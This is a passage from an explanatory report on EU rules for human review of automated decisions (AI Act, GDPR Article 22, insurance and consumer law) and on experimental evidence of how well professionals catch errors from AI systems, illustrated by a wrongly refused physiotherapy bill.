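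The EDPS also recommends planting anomalies, provided they do not affect individuals or harm operators' performance, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Its earlier paper gives airport-style X-ray screening as a model. The software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. A health fund could do something similar with invented patients, as long as it sent no letters or payments.

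Neither authority sets a required review time or a pass mark. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that no single amount of time suits every decision and that its guidance is not a checklist. The EDPS offers a checklist for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance. An organisation could satisfy many of its entries with policies and training records while its handlers continued to confirm wrong refusals. A test with planted errors is harder to pass with paperwork because it measures whether handlers catch the errors.

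Testing reviewers can also do harm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring may make assessors less willing to question the algorithm openly. It wants them to feel free to override the algorithm without being punished for honest mistakes, although the organisation still has to check the quality of their work. A fund that uses planted errors to check whether handlers have enough time will probably learn more than one that uses them to rank handlers.

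A high override rate is also a warning sign. The EDPS considers a frequent need for human intervention to be evidence of a defective system, which an organisation should not put into production until it has dealt with the risks. If handlers have to correct every fifth proposal, the fund should fix the software or stop using it, even if they catch every mistake.

### Whether reviewers face a higher standard than unaided decision-makers

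A defender of automation could object that these conditions are stricter than any that claims handlers faced before. People who decided claims unaided also got tired, had prejudices and worked to quotas, and few employers tested them by planting errors in their files. If handlers used to decide 8% of claims wrongly and the software gets 2% wrong, strict oversight conditions could delay an improvement that would help patients.

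Authorities and researchers both concede parts of this argument. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that human decisions are not always better or more transparent, and that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony of appointing people to oversee a system designed to overcome their imperfections. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that if an employer automates a job because the machine does it better, a person who must check in real time that the machine is working correctly has "an impossible task".

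However, the conditions mostly restore what handlers already had when they worked without software. Someone who decides a claim from scratch has to open the doctor's letter and make the decision themselves. With software, they can finish the file without opening the letter. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and require only that an overseer be effective enough for the context.

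A fund that presents human review as its protection against software errors should be able to show that the review catches some of them. Those errors may be more systematic than human ones. A program can overlook the second page of every letter in thousands of cases, which ten handlers are unlikely to do.

The objection is stronger against planted errors and workload limits, which many unaided handlers never had. If these measures are reasonable for reviewers, they were probably reasonable for handlers too. The fairest comparison would test the old process, the software alone and the software with reviewers on the same claims. If the reviewers added nothing, the fund would have good reason to change their job, but not to keep calling it a safeguard.

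Bainbridge's problem also has a partial solution in claims work. Bainbridge thought that operators could judge a computer's decisions only at a more general level, by deciding whether they were acceptable. That may be enough for the physiotherapy bill, because the handler can see that the patient had a knee operation in May, even without being able to check how the software calculated its 94%.

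## Rights to human review where Article 14 does not apply

Article 14 does not apply when software refuses a privately insured patient's physiotherapy bill, because Annex III does not list claims management. The right to an explanation of certain decisions under Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply either, because it covers only high-risk systems on the same list. However, data protection and consumer law may entitle the patient to have a person review the refusal, and insurance supervisors can examine how the insurer uses its software.

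### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by automated means alone, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The article is not limited to listed uses or to software that counts as AI, so it can also cover simple rule-based programs that fall outside the AI Act.

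Refusing to pay several hundred euros for treatment would probably meet the threshold, because it denies the patient money that their insurance policy may entitle them to. A bank chatbot that explains how to block a lost card would not meet it, but Article 22 might well apply if the chatbot could also refuse to refund a stolen €2,000.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises full automation must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 sets no deadline for the review, but Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about the request,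 or up to three months if the request is complex.

A solely automated decision may also not rely on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the insurer needs suitable safeguards. The software that refuses the physiotherapy bill reads a doctor's letter, which contains health data, so the insurer cannot justify the refusal by its contract with the patient alone.

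National law can change the right to human review. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers approve claims automatically using health data. They may also refuse claims automatically when they apply binding fee rules for medical treatment, provided the patient can then ask for human intervention. This section would probably not cover the physiotherapy refusal, because whether treatment was medically necessary is not a question about fees.

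Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) warned in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer has far-reaching consequences for individuals and organisations. If the article only gave a right to object, an insurer could refuse every bill automatically and wait for complaints. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled the question in 2023 by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke.

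### Token involvement and the SCHUFA judgment

An insurer might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a claims handler click "confirm". The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention", and a click is arguably an intervention.

The EU's data protection authorities rejected this argument in joint guidelines revised in February 2018, which say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a handler routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision still falls under Article 22.

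The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

The CJEU went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision.

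Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The difficult question was whether calculating a credit score counts as a decision. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and almost always refused applicants with a poor one. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender might not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

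The judgment could also affect insurance claims. Suppose an independent company scores physiotherapy bills for medical necessity, and insurers refuse almost every bill with a low score. The company itself might then be making automated decisions about patients, even though claims handlers at each insurer sign the refusals. It would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and it has no contract with the patients.

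How the judgment applies to an insurer that runs its own software is less clear. The CJEU case involved two organisations, whereas a single insurer cannot attribute the score to someone else. Even so, it would be odd if a handler's signature carried more weight when the score came from the handler's own company than when it came from another. The main uncertainty is how much reliance counts as "strong", because a high rate of agreement with the software does not show whether handlers read the files. The insurer would be in a much better position if it could show that its handlers opened the doctor's letters and caught planted errors.

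### The right to an explanation

A right to contest a decision is of little use to a patient who does not know why the insurer refused. In the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to CK, a customer, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK asked for an explanation, and a court in Vienna referred the dispute over how much Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose to the CJEU.

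The case concerned Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

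If Dun & Bradstreet believes that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved.

A useful explanation for the physiotherapy patient might be, "The system found no operation in your doctor's letter. If it had found one, it would have proposed payment." The patient could reply that the knee operation is on the second page. AESIA recommends the same kind of counterfactual for overseers under Article 14, but here it goes to the patient, who knows about the operation.

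### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in a data-law package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a "permission with conditions". The Commission's version would allow automated decisions under conditions largely the same as today's exceptions.

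The proposal's more practical change is to the contract exception, where automation could count as necessary even if a person could have taken the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, "necessary" has a strict meaning, and an organisation should consider less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal. An insurer whose handlers decided claims for decades would therefore find it hard to argue that the contract requires software to decide them alone.

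The member states changed position on amending Article 22 during 2026. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, but an amendment was back by May. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions but appeared to keep the looser test of necessity. Its recitals add that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took much the same approach.

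Both drafts keep the right to human intervention and the restriction on health data. The change would therefore help insurers more with car damage claims than with medical claims. A motor insurer could refuse claims automatically under the contract exception and provide human intervention only to customers who asked for it. A health insurer would still need explicit consent or a law that allowed it to use the medical data.

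None of this is law yet, and the 2018 wording applies until the Council and Parliament agree. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the agreement's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament also has a position, which is due in February according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

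### Newer rights in particular sectors

Several newer laws contain their own rights to human involvement. Some of them apply even if a person took part in the original decision.

| Law | What triggers it | What the person can demand | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance financial services, Directive 2023/2673 | A firm uses online tools, such as a chatbot, to sell a financial service at a distance | A person to talk to before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards | 19 June 2026 |
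| Consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225 | A creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review of the check and the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform work, Directive 2024/2831 | A platform uses an automated system to take or support a decision about a worker | An explanation and a review, with a written reply within two weeks | 2 December 2026 |
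| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A user complains about an online platform's decision, such as removing a post | A decision on the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff | 17 February 2024 |

The first three are directives, which member states must turn into national law. If a country is late, its residents generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private bank or platform. The start date for platform work is the deadline for those national laws.

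The directive on distance financial services, which adds Article 16d to the Consumer Rights Directive, is the most relevant to a bank's chatbot. A customer discussing a savings account with a chatbot can insist on speaking to a person in the language of the pre-contractual information. The right is part of a duty to explain the contract, so the person has to answer questions but does not necessarily have to reconsider a decision. The right continues after signing in "justified cases", which the directive does not define. A disputed insurance refusal seems a good candidate, but sector rules on explanations can take precedence over Article 16d, and an insurer might argue that insurance law applies instead.

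Article 18 of the consumer credit directive goes further. It applies if the creditworthiness check *involves* automated processing, so the bank cannot avoid it by adding an employee to the process. The applicant can demand a review of both the check and the loan decision, and the bank must tell rejected applicants about this right. Credit-scoring software is also high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 will apply to it too from December 2027. Neither rule covers a chatbot that only helps customers fill in the application, but both cover the scoring that follows.

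Platform work has the strictest rules. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, which is more than Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The platform must also provide enough staff for oversight, a duty the AI Act does not state in those terms. If a review finds that a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is not possible, compensate the worker.

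The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows software to make the first decision, such as removing a post. If the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under staff supervision and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" could mean that an employee reads every complaint, or only that an employee manages a process in which software drafts the replies. Small platforms are largely exempt, and the rule does not apply to an insurer's claims department.

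### What insurance supervisors expect

EIOPA, the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most claims software. The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law, such as the governance rules in Solvency II, to these systems, and it creates no new obligations.

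EIOPA expects human oversight throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. An insurer should therefore assess how much harm a tool could do before deciding how closely to oversee it. The insurer's management body remains responsible for the use of AI, even if a vendor supplies the software. The compliance, audit and actuarial functions have their own roles, and staff need suitable training. EIOPA's opinion also covers fairness, data governance, record-keeping and explainability.

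The opinion is the closest equivalent to Article 14 for the private insurer. A supervisor could ask how long handlers have for each refusal and how often the software misses the second page of a letter, even if no patient has complained. But the opinion sets no minimum review time, and patients cannot base a claim on it. How much it helps them depends on whether national supervisors choose to examine claims refusals when they also have to oversee matters such as the insurer's solvency.

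### Knowing about the machine and reaching a person

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. The requirement covers helpline voice bots as well as text chatbots. It entitles the customer only to this information, so an insurer can disclose that its chatbot is an AI system without offering any way to reach an employee.

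Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, bars large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications from relying solely on answering machines or similar automated systems. Customers can ask to speak to a person. The law also sets a target of answering most calls within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. Financial firms have their own complaint rules, so it may take some work to establish which obligations apply to a Spanish insurer's helpline.

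Online services have a weaker version of this duty across the EU. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires intermediary services, such as hosting companies and social networks, to give users a contact channel that does not rely solely on automated tools.

These rules limit how far a company can raise its deflection rate, because some customers who now give up on the chatbot would ask for a person instead. The rules do not give that person any power. A helpline agent in Madrid may answer within three minutes but see only that the claim's status is "refused".

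### The refused physiotherapy bill

Suppose a private insurer's software reads only the first page of a doctor's letter, misses a knee operation mentioned later, and proposes refusing the bill. The patient's rights depend largely on what happens between that proposal and the refusal letter.

If nobody looked at the case, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The refusal was probably unlawful from the start unless the patient had explicitly consented to the automated use of their health data or national law allowed it. With valid consent, the insurer could refuse automatically but would have to have a person review the refusal if the patient asked. Either way, the patient can also demand an explanation, which may reveal that the software did not find the operation.

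If a handler confirmed the refusal after only a glance, Article 22 of the GDPR probably still protects the patient, because token involvement does not count, but this is difficult to prove. The refusal letter may carry the handler's name, and an insurer that believes a person made the decision will not tell the patient that Article 22 applies. A data protection authority could ask for the logs, since the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, but the patient would first have to suspect that there was something to complain about.

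The gap is largest when the handler made a real effort. Suppose the handler spent four minutes on the case, read the summary on the screen and the first page of the letter, thought about the policy and agreed with the software. That is probably enough human involvement to take the refusal outside Article 22. Article 14 would have required the provider to build a screen that helps the handler notice the missing page, but it does not apply to this software. The patient can still rely on the insurance contract and use the insurer's complaints process, an ombudsman or a court, but none of these routes requires anyone to fix the screen.

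The remaining rules give the patient little more. If they ask the insurer's chatbot about the refusal, Article 50 ensures that they know it is a chatbot. If they bought the policy online, they may be able to insist on an explanation from a person. The insurance supervisor can examine the software, but the patient does not control that procedure.

A right to review helps only the patients who use it. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 200 bills a year because it misses second pages, and one patient in ten objects. If the reviewers read the whole letter each time, 20 patients get their money and the other 180 do not. At 12 minutes each, the 20 reviews take four hours of staff time a year, so the insurer can honour the right in full and still meet almost any savings target. The cost would rise if more patients objected, so the insurer has a reason to keep the notice about human review short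 and near the bottom of the refusal letter.

Article 14, by contrast, would oblige the provider to make the fault easier to find in all 200 patients' cases, but it would not entitle any patient to a review. A public health fund whose software is high-risk will be subject to both kinds of rule, because the GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act. The person who answers an objection there may well use the same screen as the handler who made the mistake, so improving the screen to comply with Article 14 also makes the individual review more likely to succeed. The private insurer's patients get that benefit only if the vendor sells the same product to the insurer and the fund.

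## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

Article 14 and the rights to human review rely on people to notice when software is wrong. In experiments, people catch some errors and miss many. How many they catch depends heavily on the task and how the system presents its output. Wrong advice can also lead medical experts to abandon correct judgements.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

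Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from noise. Two of its rates describe how well a reviewer works. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs overridden. A reviewer who confirms everything scores 0% on both, and one who overrides everything scores 100% on both.

Suppose a health fund's software proposes decisions on 1,000 physiotherapy bills and gets 50 of them wrong. The table compares three invented reviewers.

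| Reviewer | Wrong proposals overridden (hit rate) | Correct proposals overridden (false-alarm rate) | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 |
| Trusting | 30 of 50 (60%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 58 |
| Suspicious | 38 of 50 (76%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 107 |
| Reads the whole doctor's letter | 45 of 50 (90%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 24 |

The trusting reviewer corrects 30 mistakes but makes 38 new ones, so the fund ends up with eight more wrong decisions than it would have without review. If *e* is the software's error rate, review reduces wrong decisions only when the hit rate times *e* is greater than the false-alarm rate times (1 − *e*). With a 5% error rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, the reviewer needs a hit rate above 76%.

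The suspicious reviewer overrides more often but is no better at telling wrong proposals from correct ones. Psychologists measure this ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The trusting and suspicious reviewers both have a d′ of about 2.0, while the reviewer who reads the letter has a d′ of about 3.3. A manager who only tells staff to override more will probably raise both rates. Staff need better information, or more time to use it, to raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate.

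These totals count every mistake equally, which a fund may not want to do. A wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong payment costs the fund a few hundred euros. If reviewers see only proposed refusals, their false alarms never hurt a patient, and the fund could reasonably accept several false alarms for each wrong refusal they catch.

Automation bias lowers the hit rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken, which raises the false-alarm rate.

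### Experiments with language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

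The radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. Those who saw the single diagnosis scored 5.0 points higher than that group, and those who saw the list 2.5 points higher, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

In the cases GPT-4 got wrong, however, radiologists repeated its errors most often when they saw a list of alternative diagnoses, which is standard clinical practice. With the list, they repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 25% to 31% of cases when they saw a single diagnosis, and in 30% when they saw the reasoning.

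Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses give little support to this conclusion, because radiologists repeated GPT-4's errors about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves, so the rate of repeated errors does not measure GPT-4's influence alone.

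An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group did significantly worse. The trial did not include a comparison with physicians who received no advice, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better alone.

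### Wrong advice and experienced readers

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also compared wrong advice with correct advice, and split the results by experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

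| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists got about four in five mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and fewer than half right when it was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of this gap may reflect help from the correct ones. The AI product was fictitious, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI, and its 30% error rate is high for a system on sale. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure baseline accuracy. Wrong AI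 advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in pathology. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases of automation bias make up about 7% of all assessments. Because that total includes assessments in which the AI was right, the percentage cannot be compared directly with the mammography results, which cover only wrong suggestions.

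### Whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of oversight that Article 14 expects in recruitment and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

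The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. About a third of the professionals worked with each kind, and the rest chose without AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

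The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore did not remove the system's discrimination, even though the professionals knew about it.

The participants did not follow either AI blindly. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But even a weak influence can produce discrimination if it pushes thousands of decisions in the same direction.

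The pay scheme may have contributed to the result. The professionals earned money when their chosen applicants added up numbers well or returned more of the loan, but nothing for being fair. This makes the experiment a weaker test of what people can do when their task is to prevent discrimination, though many workplaces have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether the decisions had been right.

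### Selective trust

People may also follow advice selectively, accepting what fits their expectations. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, so they found no automation bias. In another experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

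When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this test shortly after the scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness may help, at least soon after a scandal.

Rejecting good advice is also common outside government. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study covered only errors of commission, so it does not show how often people miss a problem the system never raised, such as a knee operation mentioned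 on the second page of a doctor's letter.

### When people and AI do better together

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task, so meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, show the general pattern better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

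People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one study, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a claims reviewer does.

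Later evidence first seemed to weaken the finding and then strengthened it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

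The loss in the newer analysis is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only a sample of 30 at each stage. Still, the results from two largely separate sets of studies are in the same direction.

Organisations are most likely to automate claims when the software is more accurate than their staff. In the 2024 analysis, human involvement made the results worse in this situation. But the experiments generally had people decide every case, and measured average performance. A reviewer who checks only refusals, and can obtain information the software lacks, has a better chance of improving the decisions. Average accuracy also does not show whether the remaining mistakes fall mainly on people with unusual circumstances, who may need a human reviewer most.

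### Why people miss errors

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both complacency (checking a system too little) and automation bias (favouring its advice) to how people allocate limited attention.

This account suggests that vigilance falls when errors are rare. A handler who reads 40 proposals a day from software with a 1% error rate will see a wrong one about twice a week. After hundreds of correct proposals, it is fairly sensible for the handler to shift attention to other work, even though this makes the next error easier to miss. The experiments rarely reproduce this situation. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of the radiology cases, and 30% of the later mammography suggestions were wrong. Reviewers of more accurate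 software could catch a smaller share of errors than the reviewers in these studies did.

People are also less likely to correct an error if doing so takes effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction required extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. A handler can check a date on a bill in seconds, but checking whether six weeks of physiotherapy were medically necessary may mean reading the whole file.

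Time pressure may increase reliance on the system, according to studies summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The pathology experiment suggests that it can also make mistakes larger. Experts followed wrong advice in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

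Explanations can increase trust without helping people find mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* describes research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it because checking the output was easier than solving the task alone. If an explanation reads "no operation found", the handler still has to search the letter, but one that shows which pages the software read might help the handler spot the missing page quickly. This difference may be why the meta-analyses disagree. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. The 2026 result concerns overall performance, not how many errors people caught.

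Language models may make the problem worse because their text is fluent and confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### What improves detection

Some of the best recent evidence is about warnings on individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The nudges were a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families.

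Physicians who saw these traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues take seconds to read, so they could suit a claims department with little time per file. But the score does not measure how many of the errors physicians caught, and a green light might make them less careful about an error that all three models missed.

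Another method is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the system's output. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. The pathologists and the West Point participants all gave their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones.

Judging a bill before seeing the system's proposal also takes a lot of time, roughly as long as deciding it unaided. If that takes a claims handler 12 minutes and the insurer's savings target leaves 104 seconds per claim, the handler would have time to do this for about one claim in seven, with none left for the others. A quicker version might ask the handler to answer one question before seeing the proposal, such as whether the patient has had an operation, which would at least require them to open the letter.

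Dividing the work may be more efficient than having a person repeat it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two performed better alone. The software could extract dates and amounts from the physiotherapy bill, for example, while the handler decides whether the treatment was necessary. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is an association across studies and may have other causes. Their 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

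General training appears insufficient, since physicians with 20 hours of AI instruction still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Training on the particular mistakes a system makes seems more promising, because a handler who has seen ten refusals caused by a missing second page knows to check for missing pages. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which draws on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experiment did not test this, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

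More time should help when the answer is in the file and the reviewer has not yet read it. The pathology experiment compared work with and without time pressure, but it does not show how much each extra minute helps, and a result for tissue images would be hard to apply to insurance bills. An organisation can measure the effect of extra time on its own cases by planting the same errors and varying how long reviewers have.

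Making people answer for their decisions may also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Explaining a sample of decisions to a colleague would take little time, but the sample would need to include confirmations as well as overrides.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can do more harm than good. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decision. Green finds that the evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that people can do this effectively. If people cannot catch the errors, the condition protects nobody, but it still makes the algorithm look acceptable and so reduces the scrutiny it would otherwise receive. Green concludes that such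 policies legitimise flawed algorithms, as Wilson and colleagues recount.

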